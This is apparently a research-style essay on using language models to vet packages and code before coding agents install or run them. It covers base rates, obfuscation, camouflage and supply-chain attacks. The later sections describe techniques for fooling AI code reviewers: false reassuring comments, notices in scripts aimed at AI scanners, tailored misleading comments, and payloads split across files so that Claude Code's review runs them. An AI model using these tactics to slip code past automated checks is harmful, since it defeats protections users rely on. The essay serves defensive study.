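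A newer model isn't always a better detector. Zhao and colleagues tested five models in MalTotal, and Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest F1 in all five programming languages, below even GPT-3.5 Turbo. It caught plenty of malware but raised more false alarms, with 79% precision on JavaScript, compared with 93% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 was MalTotal's standard model, so the prompt may have suited it better. Replacing the model changed the balance between missed malware and false alarms, so anyone who upgrades a checker's model would need to measure both again.

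### What rarity does to a good score

Research datasets usually contain about as many malicious packages as benign ones. Real registries don't, and this changes what an alarm means.

Suppose a checker with 95% recall and a 5% false-block rate screens 100 malicious packages and 1,000 benign ones, the ten-to-one ratio of benign to malicious packages that Ryan and colleagues chose for their collection. It would block 95 malicious packages and 50 benign ones, so its precision would be 95 ÷ 145, or about 66%.

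Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI actually has about 73 benign packages for each malicious one. At that ratio, 100 malicious packages come with 7,300 benign ones. The same checker still blocks 95 of the malicious packages, but it now also blocks 365 benign ones. Its precision drops to 95 ÷ 460, or about 21%, which means about four out of five alarms are false.

In general, if *r* is recall, *f* is the false-block rate and there are *k* benign packages for each malicious one, then:

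precision = *r* ÷ (*r* + *k* × *f*)

The table keeps recall at 95% and varies the other two:

| False-block rate | 10 benign per malicious | 73 benign per malicious | 1,000 benign per malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 21% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 57% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 93% | 49% |

The ratio in the 1,000-to-one column is plausible. The estimate of 73 compares all the packages now on PyPI with roughly 10,000 malicious ones that researchers have recorded, many of which PyPI has since removed. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) instead scanned 91,949 packages as they arrived on PyPI over 37 days. Their conventional machine-learning detector found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, or roughly one in 1,000. The true share must be somewhat higher, since the detector will have missed some.

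PyGuard reports a much higher share of malicious packages. Of 8,249 newly released PyPI packages scanned in 2024, 219 were confirmed as malicious, about one in 38. The two scans cover different periods and probably different kinds of upload, so a single base rate for PyPI may not be very informative.

Both detectors were usable because they rarely raised false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues tuned their detector to a false-block rate of about 0.1%. It raised 2.2 false alarms a day, and slightly more than half of its alarms were real. PyGuard flagged 233 packages, 14 of which were harmless. PyPI began its own scanning pilot in 2020 and ended it two years later because it produced too many false alarms.

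IntelGuard's 98% precision in the npm comparison also depends on the ratio of benign to malicious packages. The dataset had about 1.1 benign packages per malicious one, and IntelGuard wrongly blocked 108 of the 7,288 benign ones, or 1.5%. With 73 benign packages per malicious one, the same error rates would give a precision of about 46%. That estimate is probably a little low, because the benign packages in the dataset were popular ones, which tend to be large and to set off more false alarms.

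### One package, about to be installed

An agent that is about to install a package can spend more time checking it than a registry scanner can. The rebuilt SocketAI took 146 seconds per package, compared with 2.6 for GuardDog, so it is too slow for a whole registry but tolerable for one unfamiliar package. Reading the large npm files with GPT-5.6 Luna cost less than two cents per file.

The agent can also look up how many people use the package, how old it is and who published it, information that the models in Ryan and colleagues' test lacked. It can also compare the package's behaviour with its intended purpose. Of the 7,889 pieces of expert reasoning extracted from security reports for IntelGuard, 58% relied on behaviour that contradicted the package's purpose. If an agent needs a charting library, for example, a package that reads saved passwords is suspicious. But the package benchmarks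 here don't test whether agents actually make these checks.

An agent has to read a package's code before installing it to get any of the accuracy these studies report, because the install command contains only a name and perhaps a version. In the npm comparison, 72% of the malicious packages used installation scripts, so an agent that installs one of these before inspecting it has already run the attack.

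Installing a package also installs its dependencies. Earlier research cited by Guo and colleagues found that an average npm package relies on 79 third-party packages. If a checker reads all 80 packages with a false-block rate of 1% each, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 8%. Skipping the dependencies isn't safe, because 8 of PyGuard's 19 misses were packages that did nothing harmful themselves but pulled in a malicious dependency.

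The share of agent-installed packages that are malicious is unknown. Agents probably install mostly well-known packages, which are rarely malicious, so if a checker wrongly blocked 5% of safe packages, nearly all the packages it blocked would be safe. But popular packages can still be compromised. In June 2026 attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, an npm package with over 100,000 downloads a week, and the malicious file was so large that many scanners would skip it.

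The odds are different when the agent's own model supplied the package name. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register a malicious package under such a name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found 104 package names that all five invented. The registry-wide base rate is a poor guide to these names, because attackers have a reason to choose them. If one in ten packages with such names were malicious, the same checker, with its 5% false-block rate, would be right about two-thirds of the time when it blocked one.

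## Code made hard to read

Most of the malware in those tests was plain code. But an author can run finished code through an obfuscator, a program that rewrites it so that it behaves the same but is hard to read. A judge then has less evidence of what the code is meant to do, and can miss harm that the obfuscation hides or block harmless code because it is hard to read.

### What each technique hides

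The simplest technique renames identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions. A function called `upload_backup` becomes something like `_0x3fa2`, so the reader loses the author's hint about its purpose. Built-in and library functions usually keep their names because the program needs those names to call them, so the reader can still see a call that opens a network connection or deletes a file.

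Language models depend on the names in code more than they should. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that models got worse at summarising a program's purpose once its names were removed. They also got worse at predicting its output, even though the output doesn't depend on the names. Programmers also use names as "beacons" when they work out what code is for, according to earlier research described in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026).

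Another technique is to store strings, the pieces of text inside a program such as web addresses, file paths and system commands, in scrambled form and restore them while the program runs. A reader can still see that the program sends something, but not where. In the earlier two-line upload script, an encoded address would stop the judge from checking whether the storage space belongs to the user. Some languages, including JavaScript and Python, also let a program look up a function by a name stored as text, so encoding the name can hide a call to a sensitive function.

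Encodings vary in how hard they are to reverse. Anyone can reverse Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Reversing encryption requires a key, but the key is often in the same file because the program needs it to decrypt the code.

Obfuscators can also rearrange control flow, the order in which a program's steps run. Control-flow flattening cuts the program into blocks, puts them inside one loop, and uses a variable to select the next block. The calls are still there, but it is harder to tell when they happen, such as whether an upload always runs or only runs after a certain date. Dead code, which never affects the result, makes the file longer and the parts that matter harder to find.

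Packing hides the most from a reader. It stores a whole program as compressed or encrypted data, next to a small loader that unpacks and runs it. The reader can tell that the loader turns data into running code, but can't see any of the calls the unpacked program will make.

Real obfuscators combine these techniques. *JsDeObsBench* (Chen, Jin and Lin, 2025) lists seven common changes to JavaScript, including two that resist analysis directly. One detects and disrupts debugging tools, and the other makes the program break if someone reformats it. Both are standard options in a popular free obfuscator.

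### Honest code that is hard to read

Minified web code is a common example of code made hard to read for a harmless reason. Before publishing a website, developers usually run its JavaScript through a tool that removes spaces and comments and shortens names, so that pages load faster. The result is often one very long line full of variables called `a` and `b`. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found over 40% of JavaScript on online platforms was obfuscated or minified. That figure doesn't separate the two, and most of the code it covers may only be minified.

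Some honest developers want to hide how their code works. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) lists protecting intellectual property, deterring tampering and making reverse engineering harder as reasons. The practice is common for applications that run on customers' devices, where the vendor can't control who inspects the code.

A coding agent that works on websites will therefore run unreadable code all the time. A checker would be useless if it blocked all of this code, but easy to fool if it allowed it without scrutiny. The research that Chen and colleagues cite also found that obfuscation raised the miss rate of malicious-JavaScript detectors by 21.8%.

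### Two tests on obfuscated Python packages

The developers of PyGuard and IntelGuard, the two detectors that compare new code with known cases, both tested what obfuscation does to a model's verdict. For PyGuard, Guo and colleagues took 1,050 malicious and 1,019 benign packages and put all of them through the same free obfuscator, which renamed variables, flattened control flow and encoded strings. These are some of the results:

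| Judge | Accuracy | Misses (of 1,050) | False alarms (of 1,019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.6% | 13 | 637 |
| SocketAI (language models in three rounds) | 84.1% | 131 | 198 |
| GuardDog (fixed rules) | 89.6% | 181 | 25 |
| PyGuard with GPT-4.1 mini | 97.7% | 12 | 36 |
| PyGuard with GPT-4.1 | 98.3% | 10 | 25 |

GPT-4.1 alone still caught nearly all the malware, but only because it classified most packages as malware. Its false-block rate, the share of honest packages it would have blocked, was about 63%, compared with 5% on ordinary packages.

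The IntelGuard test used the same obfuscator on 1,041 malicious and 1,019 benign packages, but with different models. GPT-4o had much the same problem as GPT-4.1, with a false-block rate of 62%. GPT-4o mini had the opposite problem and missed about 85% of the malware. IntelGuard itself was 96.5% accurate and missed 28 malicious packages.

Guo and colleagues attribute the false alarms to GPT models treating obfuscation itself as malicious, and the misses to the model failing to identify which features still matter once the code has changed. Both explanations are plausible, but together they fit any result, so they don't help predict what another model would do. Perhaps a model gives a default answer when it can't interpret the code, and that default varies with the model and the prompt. SocketAI's results also suggest this. It used GPT-4.1 together with a smaller model, but its three-round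 procedure produced less than a third as many false alarms and ten times as many misses as GPT-4.1 alone.

These tests also heavily penalize a judge that is suspicious of obfuscation, because every package was obfuscated, whether malicious or benign. If benign Python packages are rarely obfuscated in practice, GPT-4.1's suspicion of obfuscated code would cause far fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

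### Why known behaviour helped

PyGuard reduced the false alarms from 637 to 25 with the same underlying model. It compares sequences of actions, which this kind of obfuscation doesn't change. A reverse shell, for example, becomes "create a socket, connect to an outside machine, redirect input, output and errors to it", where a socket is one end of a network connection. The sequence doesn't include variable names, so renaming them has no effect, and flattening doesn't change the order in which the actions run.

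The knowledge base also gives the model reasons to judge strange-looking code benign. Of PyGuard's 278 patterns that occurred in only one class of code, 192 were benign. One benign pattern is to read a setting, start another program and read its output. Without the knowledge base, GPT-4.1 had no such patterns to weigh against the code's suspicious appearance. When Guo and colleagues used the same knowledge to recheck the alarms of OSSGadget, a rule-based scanner, its false alarms on the obfuscated packages fell from 856 to 33, while its misses rose only from 152 to 162.

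IntelGuard similarly benefits from describing behaviour in words. In one example, the code downloads a script and runs it. After renaming, the code's similarity score with the known case was only 0.42, but the description of its behaviour scored 0.93.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the knowledge itself. PyGuard also has a model first pick out the relevant code and work through the obfuscation, so the comparison with GPT-4.1 alone measures the combined effect of the knowledge and these steps. The IntelGuard comparison is even weaker evidence, because IntelGuard ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a newer model than the two it was compared with.

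The benefit also depends on the calls remaining visible. The obfuscator in these tests did not pack the programs, and a packed program would leave PyGuard little to translate except the loader. The 98% figure therefore shows that PyGuard handles scrambled names and rearranged steps well, but not that it can handle obfuscation in general.

### Finding what a script hides

A judge sometimes needs an exact hidden value, such as the address that will receive the user's files. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find such values in 634 real malicious scripts, written in JavaScript, PowerShell and VBScript (the last two are scripting languages for Windows). Two security experts worked out by hand which web addresses, domains, IP addresses and files each script would use. Ten models then looked for the same values by reading each script without running it.

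GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest F1 at 65.4%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.0%. The best conventional tool, which searches for text that looks like an address, scored 22.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra did worse on PowerShell (57%) than on recent JavaScript (65%).

The share of values that each model found depended heavily on how the script hid them:

| What the reader must do | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
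|---|---|---|---|
| Read a value in plain sight | 91.7% | 89.4% | 66.9% |
| Join or reorder pieces, one step | 90.9% | 88.3% | 27.8% |
| Decode, one step | 82.4% | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| Undo two steps | 69.9% | 69.2% | 2.6% |
| Undo three or more steps | 19.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Follow logic specific to the script | 35.4% | 46.1% | 1.5% |

The row for three or more steps covers only 21 values, so the gap between the two leading models there is one value. The last row covers 1,230, almost half of all the values in the test, so it describes the usual case in this malware. Values that a script builds in a loop were the hardest for the leading models. To find one, the model has to track exactly how the text changes on every pass, and one mistake gives the wrong address.

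When the small models were wrong, they often copied example addresses from the prompt, which a program could easily filter out. The leading models' errors were more often slightly garbled versions of the real address. These are worse for a user who has to approve a connection, because a nearly correct address looks credible.

Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, planted an IP address in 336 harmless JavaScript programs and concealed it in 12 ways. Four of the five models, which mostly date from 2024, found the address every time despite Base64, renaming, dead code or flattening. When the program encrypted the address, they almost never found it, even though the key and the decryption routine were in the same file.

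The prompt may explain part of that collapse. Decryption takes many exact steps, and Morales and colleagues asked for only "yes", "no" or "don't know" and the address, which left no room to write those steps out. Kim and colleagues asked for a written analysis first. Still, it would be unwise to expect any model to carry out strong encryption reliably in prose, when an ordinary program can do it instantly.

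Kim and colleagues found that decoding tools gave Qwen3-8B limited help. With the tools, it found 73% of the values in plain sight, compared with 67% without them, and it copied far fewer examples from the prompt. But it found no more than 3% of the values that depended on a script's own logic, with or without the tools or extra training. A small model may not know which tool to use, so a stronger one could gain more.

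A judge can sometimes decide whether to block code without recovering a value the code hides. If a charting package decrypts an address and sends the user's files there, the judge has enough reason to block the package. The address matters when the upload might be legitimate, as with a backup.

### Rewriting the code in readable form

A model can try to turn obfuscated code back into readable code before judging it. Chen and colleagues tested this first step on 36,260 programs, which they made by applying various combinations of obfuscation techniques to 1,298 JavaScript solutions to programming problems. Each problem came with test cases, so they could run the rewritten code and check whether it still worked.

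GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the best of the six tested, produced working code 93% of the time, compared with 84% for each of two conventional deobfuscators. Its versions were also simpler and closer to the originals. Encoding strings caused more failures than any other single technique. Across the six models, 47% of rewrites of code with encoded strings worked, compared with 79% for code that had only lost its spacing and comments. When six techniques were combined, GPT-4o's success rate fell to about 20% and the other models' to about 2%.

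The failures matter because the harness runs the original code, not the model's rewrite. In one case, a model misread two encoded numbers and changed the order in which the program joined its inputs. The rewrite looked fine but described a different program. Names can also mislead. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names in the code it reconstructed.

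Models did much worse on malware. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 4,515 malicious programs, the average share of rewrites that behaved like the original fell from 63% to 15%. Many of these programs were already obfuscated, and GPT-4o refused many of the requests. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also refused Kim and colleagues' samples and had to be left out of that study. Anyone building a checker needs to decide in advance how it will handle refusals. Blocking the code is safe but adds false alarms, while treating a refusal as "no problem found" would let through the code that triggered the refusal.

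More recent work suggests dividing the task between language models and conventional tools. CASCADE, which Google uses in production, combines Gemini with conventional compiler techniques. Morales and colleagues report that it identifies almost all the helper functions that obfuscators add, and has recovered thousands of hidden strings with high accuracy. Models are most useful for tasks with no exact answer to compute, such as choosing sensible names. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) found that they largely outperform older methods at naming. In its opening example, a model restored three of five original names exactly and proposed reasonable alternatives for the other two.

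Compiled programs, which consist of machine instructions instead of source code, are even harder to read. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) concludes that general reasoning models make such code more readable, but that reliably recovering the logic of real malware requires a model trained for the task.

### Obfuscation as evidence of bad intent

It is tempting to treat obfuscation as a confession, on the grounds that honest authors have nothing to hide. How much it really shows depends on how common it is in both kinds of code:

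odds of malice after seeing obfuscation = odds before × (share of malicious code that is obfuscated ÷ share of honest code that is obfuscated)

Unreadable code can be weak evidence of malice. Suppose there is one malicious file for every 1,000 honest ones, and 40% of the honest files are obfuscated or minified. Even if every malicious file were obfuscated, finding unreadable code would raise the odds that a file is malicious only by a factor of 2.5, from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 400. And most malware isn't obfuscated. In the npm comparison, about 80% of malicious versions used no evasion technique, and Guo and colleagues found obfuscation in only 13 of the 219 malicious packages from PyGuard's live scan of PyPI. If 20% of malicious files and 40% of honest ones were unreadable, unreadable code would be slight evidence that a file is honest. That probably isn't true of npm, because the 40% comes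 from online JavaScript in general and includes minified code.

Specific techniques can be much stronger evidence of malice. Suppose 10% of malicious packages contain an encrypted program that they unpack and run, but only 0.1% of honest packages do. Finding such a program would raise the odds that a package is malicious by a factor of 100, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. These percentages are invented, but it is plausible that malicious packages use this technique more often, because encrypting an installation script doesn't help the person installing it, whereas shortening names makes a web page load faster. A checker should therefore identify the kind of obfuscation and consider whether this sort of software has an ordinary reason to use it.

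Human analysts already reason this way. One report in IntelGuard's collection describes an npm package that posed as a library for Amazon's storage service. It hid code in a logo image and ran that code during installation. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, the analysts objected that a storage library has no legitimate reason to execute the contents of an image. They could see that mismatch without decoding the hidden program.

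Without such a mismatch, "I can't read this" is a more accurate verdict than "this is malicious". It is also more useful, because the acting agent can often look for the readable source of a minified library but can do little with a false accusation.

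## Code made to look ordinary

Camouflaged code is misleading but, unlike obfuscated code, easy to read. Suppose the upload function in the charting package from the earlier example is named `save_chart_backup` and has a comment saying that the user turned on backups. A judge can follow every line and still be wrong about whom the upload serves. Obfuscation at least alerts the judge that something is unclear, which good camouflage does not do.

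An author can mislead a reader through names, comments or a plausible description of what the code is for. They can also spread the harmful part through a lot of useful code, or include text addressed to the model that will judge it. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code change that replaces a safe way of starting another program with one that can let an outsider add commands. The change is presented as routine tidying in its description, which omits the security consequence.

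Most controlled studies of camouflage test whether models can find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) rather than malicious packages. Large public collections pair vulnerable code with its corrected version, so researchers can leave the code unchanged and vary only the words around it. The same disguises probably help hide malicious code too, but the size of the effect may differ.

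### Why models are exposed

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes source code as having two channels. The formal channel determines what the program does. The natural-language channel consists of names, comments and documentation, which the compiler ignores but people read. A language model reads both channels and its own instructions as one run of text, so it may treat a comment as evidence about the code, or even as an instruction.

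Using comments as evidence is often reasonable. A comment can describe parts of the program that the model can't see, such as another function that has already checked this input. Verifying every such claim would mean reading the rest of the project or rerunning someone else's tests, which is usually too much work for a single review. The model therefore has to decide how much to believe, even though a false claim may be consistent with all the code it can see. In the upload example, a comment saying that the storage space belongs to the user would be such a claim.

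Wording can affect whether an attack succeeds, even when the threat stays the same. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) removed threat-related words from a security test for agents. Attacks then succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points against GPT-5-mini and 12 to 14 points against Claude Haiku 4.5. A second rewording made no clear difference, so the effect depends on which words change.

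### Same code, different description

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, gave six models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 corrected files. One prompt was neutral. Another asserted that the file was free of the specific type of vulnerability being tested. The table shows how many files each model flagged as vulnerable:

| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files, "bug-free" prompt | Corrected files, neutral prompt | Corrected files, "bug-free" prompt |
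|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The false assurance lowered every model's detection rate, by from 7 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 94 for GPT-4o-mini. But under the neutral prompt, most of the models flagged almost everything, so their high detection rates were little evidence that they could recognize vulnerable code. The assurance helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguish vulnerable files from corrected ones, because it cut flags on corrected files by 41 points and on vulnerable files by only 22. Perhaps naming the type of vulnerability helped the model look in the right place. The researchers also checked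 240 of the flags on corrected files and found that a quarter identified a different, real bug.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) varied three other things: the reputation of the code's author, the wording of the task and the result of an earlier check. Eight models judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their corrected versions, as well as 2,212 vulnerable Java and Python samples.

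The wording of the task had the most consistent effect. One prompt stressed that recognising safe code keeps work moving, and another stressed that a missed vulnerability could lead to a security breach. All eight models detected fewer vulnerabilities with the first prompt. On the C and C++ code, the gap ranged from 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 36 points for Llama 4. Nearly all of the gap came from the first prompt, which lowered detection by 25 points on average compared with a neutral one. A vendor that tells its checker not to hold up the user's work might lower detection in the same way.

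The effect of an earlier verdict varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was 28 points lower when it was told that an automated analysis had marked the code safe than when it was told the analysis had marked it vulnerable, while GPT-5.2's was 9 points higher. Attributing the code to a principal security engineer instead of a new junior developer lowered detection by about 18 points on average among the five open models, but changed it by less than 5 points for the three commercial ones.

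False alarms rose and fell almost exactly in step with detections, so the context changed how readily the models flagged code, not how well they distinguished vulnerable code from corrected code. A model could also change to the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Crediting the code to the security engineer led GPT-5.2 to flag nine vulnerable functions that it had otherwise called safe, but it identified the real flaw in only two of them.

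Precision in this test stayed between 49% and 55%, about what guessing would give when half the functions are vulnerable. A model that can barely tell the two versions apart has little evidence to weigh against reassuring wording. The author's reputation also affected judgments about twice as much for flaws that take reasoning to find as for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Models judging plainly malicious packages would presumably be harder to sway, because the code itself contains better evidence.

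Melo and colleagues reversed 150 real security fixes and presented each reversal under 15 false descriptions, making 2,250 proposed changes. At least one of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, approved 1,062 of them. Changes got through most often when their descriptions claimed earlier approval, a bug fix or a favourable expert review. The models caught most changes described as refactoring (reorganising code without altering its behaviour).

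They then gave those 1,062 changes to eight models, with a review prompt that didn't mention security. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected more than 80% of the changes that allowed SQL injection or code injection and correctly explained the danger. For changes that made a program use memory it had already released, the figures were only 30% and 20%. Detection therefore still depends heavily on how hard a flaw is to see in the code, whatever the description claims.

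### Comments that vouch for the code

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that false comments had almost no effect on how often models detected vulnerabilities. The study used 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, and compared versions with no comments to versions whose comments claimed, for example, that a security team had approved the code. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95% of the vulnerabilities without comments and 94% with the false ones. GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 92%. None of the eight models had a statistically significant change in detection rate, including three open models that detected only 53% to 72% without comments.

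The programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, so the models had little code to search for the flaw. Thornton also counted a detection whenever the reply contained a keyword for the right vulnerability, so a reply that mentioned the vulnerability only to dismiss it could count. A small audit found one reply in 14 that merely repeated a comment. Because the study didn't measure false alarms, it couldn't show whether the comments made models generally more or less willing to flag code.

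Wu and Nita-Rotaru got a similar result when they added a fixed one-sentence comment to vulnerable code, saying that the relevant value was safe. The comment overturned 3% to 17% of the correct detections by four specialised detectors. But when a second model tailored the comments to each detector's reasoning, the comments overturned more than 90%. The detectors ran on small or older models, up to GPT-4o, so the figure may not hold for current ones. Still, the contrast suggests that Thornton's result applies to generic reassurance, not to every false comment.

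Generic reassurance can also backfire. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested Claude Code and CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, on changes that brought back 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 real projects. They paired the changes with templates containing claims such as expert authorship or guaranteed correctness, making 264 combinations. Only one combination got an approval that the plain change hadn't, and the tool rejected that combination in all five repeat runs. In one review, Claude Code objected that real security engineers wouldn't need to state their credentials in a comment.

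The security company Checkmarx fooled Claude Code's security review in an example in *Bypassing Claude Code*. The code would have opened a reverse shell, but the review reported no vulnerabilities. Its explanation cited the code's location in a test directory, comments calling it a safe demo and package names ending in "-simulated". These are all normal signs of test code, and the code's author controlled all of them. This single demonstration shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

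### Text addressed to AI scanners

Some programmers put messages in their code for the model that will judge it. According to Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), the company's researchers found such messages in March 2026 in scripts for Workers, its service for running small programs on its network. One script contained thousands of lines of notices in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the project was legitimate and harmless. The researchers still noticed it during routine analysis, among a surge of scripts for disguising network traffic. The report doesn't establish whether such notices had got other scripts past a scanner.

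Cloudflare inserted similar notices into 100 scripts that it had confirmed as malicious or abusive, and gave them to seven unnamed models. Twenty notices lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. The other six models' rates changed by 10 points or less, mostly upwards, and the average across all seven barely changed. With 1,000 notices, five of the seven models detected more of the scripts than they had with none, because so much reassurance is suspicious.

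Cloudflare concludes that notices work best when they make up less than 1% of a file, where average detection was 53%, compared with 67% for the original scripts. But notices make up a tiny share mainly in large files, and the models missed most of the large files anyway. Its own breakdown by size suggests that size explains most of the drop:

| File size | Scripts | Detected without notices | Detected with 20 notices |
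|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

The notices didn't help the author in the smaller files, where the models could clearly identify the malicious code. They may have helped a little in the largest files, but the malicious code there was hard to detect mainly because of the file size.

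### Harm spread thinly

Many of those large scripts contained a few malicious lines inside a standard library. Cloudflare attributes the misses partly to dilution, in which a model overlooks a few harmful lines among thousands of ordinary ones even when it receives the whole file. That is plausible, but the figures for files over 3 MB don't show it, because the models could take in at most 2.8 MB and never saw those files whole. Some of these misses probably come from the same problem that CASHEWS found in large npm files.

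An author can also split harmful code across files so that no single file looks dangerous. Researchers at Checkmarx first hid a harmful command in a configuration file, and Claude Code's review caught it. They then split the command across several files and surrounded it with code that seemed to do something useful. This time, Claude Code wrote a test that put the pieces together and ran the test after the user confirmed. The command only opened a calculator, but a malicious one would have done its damage during the review.

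A checker that judges one file or command at a time is especially vulnerable to this, since the evidence may never all appear in one prompt. Showing it more of the project helps only up to a point, because the extra code can dilute the evidence again.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The simplest countermeasure is to tell the model to distrust comments, but the results vary by model. When Shahriar and colleagues surrounded vulnerable code with several kinds of misleading context at once, GPT-5.2 lost 33% of its correct detections. A detailed warning cut that loss to 9%. The same warning reduced the loss from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 93% to 88% for Llama 4. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the loss rose from 16% to 25% with the warning.

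Another idea is to ask what the code does before asking for a verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research on code quality in which models accepted false premises unless the prompt asked them to reason from evidence first. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested two versions of this against their tailored comments. In one, the detector judged the code alone and then reconsidered, all in a single call with the comments in view. In the other, a separate call first judged a copy of the code without comments. The table shows the share of correct detections that the comments still overturned:

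| Countermeasure | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Code first, same call | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Code first, separate call without comments | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

Asking the detectors to describe the code's behaviour first did little for three of the four while the comments were still visible. Using a separate call for this step protected VulnLLM-R completely and OpenVul about half the time. It barely helped VulTrial, in which several models debate the verdict, because models later in the debate could use the comments to dismiss the first finding. An independent reading therefore helps only if later steps can't easily discard it.

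Wu and Nita-Rotaru had more success with a filter, a separate model that deleted any comment it couldn't verify from the visible code. Fewer than 3% of the misleading comments got through. However, nobody had written those comments to get past the filter, and *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) points out a limit of any such filter. A comment can sway a decision without containing false claims or instructions, and its content looks the same as an honest opinion. The filter also deletes true comments about code elsewhere in the project, which are often the ones a judge most needs.

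Removing all the surrounding text is simpler. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that reviewers approved 32 of the 33 changes when the descriptions were tailored to each change, unlike the templates. Deleting the description restored detection in 16 of the 32, and also deleting the commit message and comments restored it in 12 more. The reviewers had approved the remaining four even without any persuasion.

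The effect of removing comments on detection is less clear. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%. But that four-point difference was not statistically significant in the main experiment, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 rose without comments. Thornton also tried judging each program twice, with and without comments, and accepting a warning from either pass. This detected 96.1% of the vulnerabilities at twice the cost, but it would also combine the false alarms from both passes.

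Giving the model warnings from a conventional code scanner did slightly better, at 96.9%. But the test favoured this method, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such scanners could detect every flaw in the test. If a scanner missed a flaw, the model would get no warning and might even be more likely to judge the code safe.

Cloudflare also recommends replacing variable names with neutral ones, but doesn't measure the effect. This would remove honest names along with misleading ones, so the defender would be mildly obfuscating the code.

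Removing the stated purpose loses the most useful evidence, because the experts in IntelGuard's collection often recognised malice by a mismatch between purpose and behaviour. A judge can keep this evidence by first describing what the bare code does, then comparing that with the author's account. In one of the tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Code approved a harmful change with a plain description, but rejected it when the description promised protection against an attack, because the code removed that protection.

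The comparison can expose only claims that the code contradicts. If the charting package's comment says that the storage account belongs to the user, the code won't contradict it, so the judge has to look for confirmation in a source the package's author couldn't edit.

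## Code fetched after the check, and what tools and test runs add

A judge can read every visible line correctly, ignore every misleading comment and still reach the wrong verdict, because the code that runs may not be the code the judge read. The verdict applies to the files as they were when the judge checked them, and those files or their dependencies can change before the run. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

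During ordinary work, a coding agent can run code that wasn't part of the check. An install command doesn't show the package's installation script. A dependency can change between two installs if the project hasn't fixed its version. A project's settings can make an editor or an agent start programs as soon as someone opens the folder. A program can also download more code while it runs. A careful judge could find an installation script or a settings file in advance, but code downloaded during the run may not exist yet when the judge decides.

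### Three public cases

litellm is a popular Python library for sending requests to models from many different companies. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company came across one of them. A plugin running inside Cursor, an AI code editor, had installed it as an indirect dependency. Its malicious file ran every time any Python program started, whether or not that program used litellm, and it collected keys, passwords and cloud credentials for the attackers. A bug also made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which is probably why FutureSearch noticed so quickly.

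According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions stayed up for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI runs the registry and breaks the time down into stages. The attackers uploaded straight to PyPI without changing the library's public source code, so a checker that had read that code carefully would have found nothing wrong.

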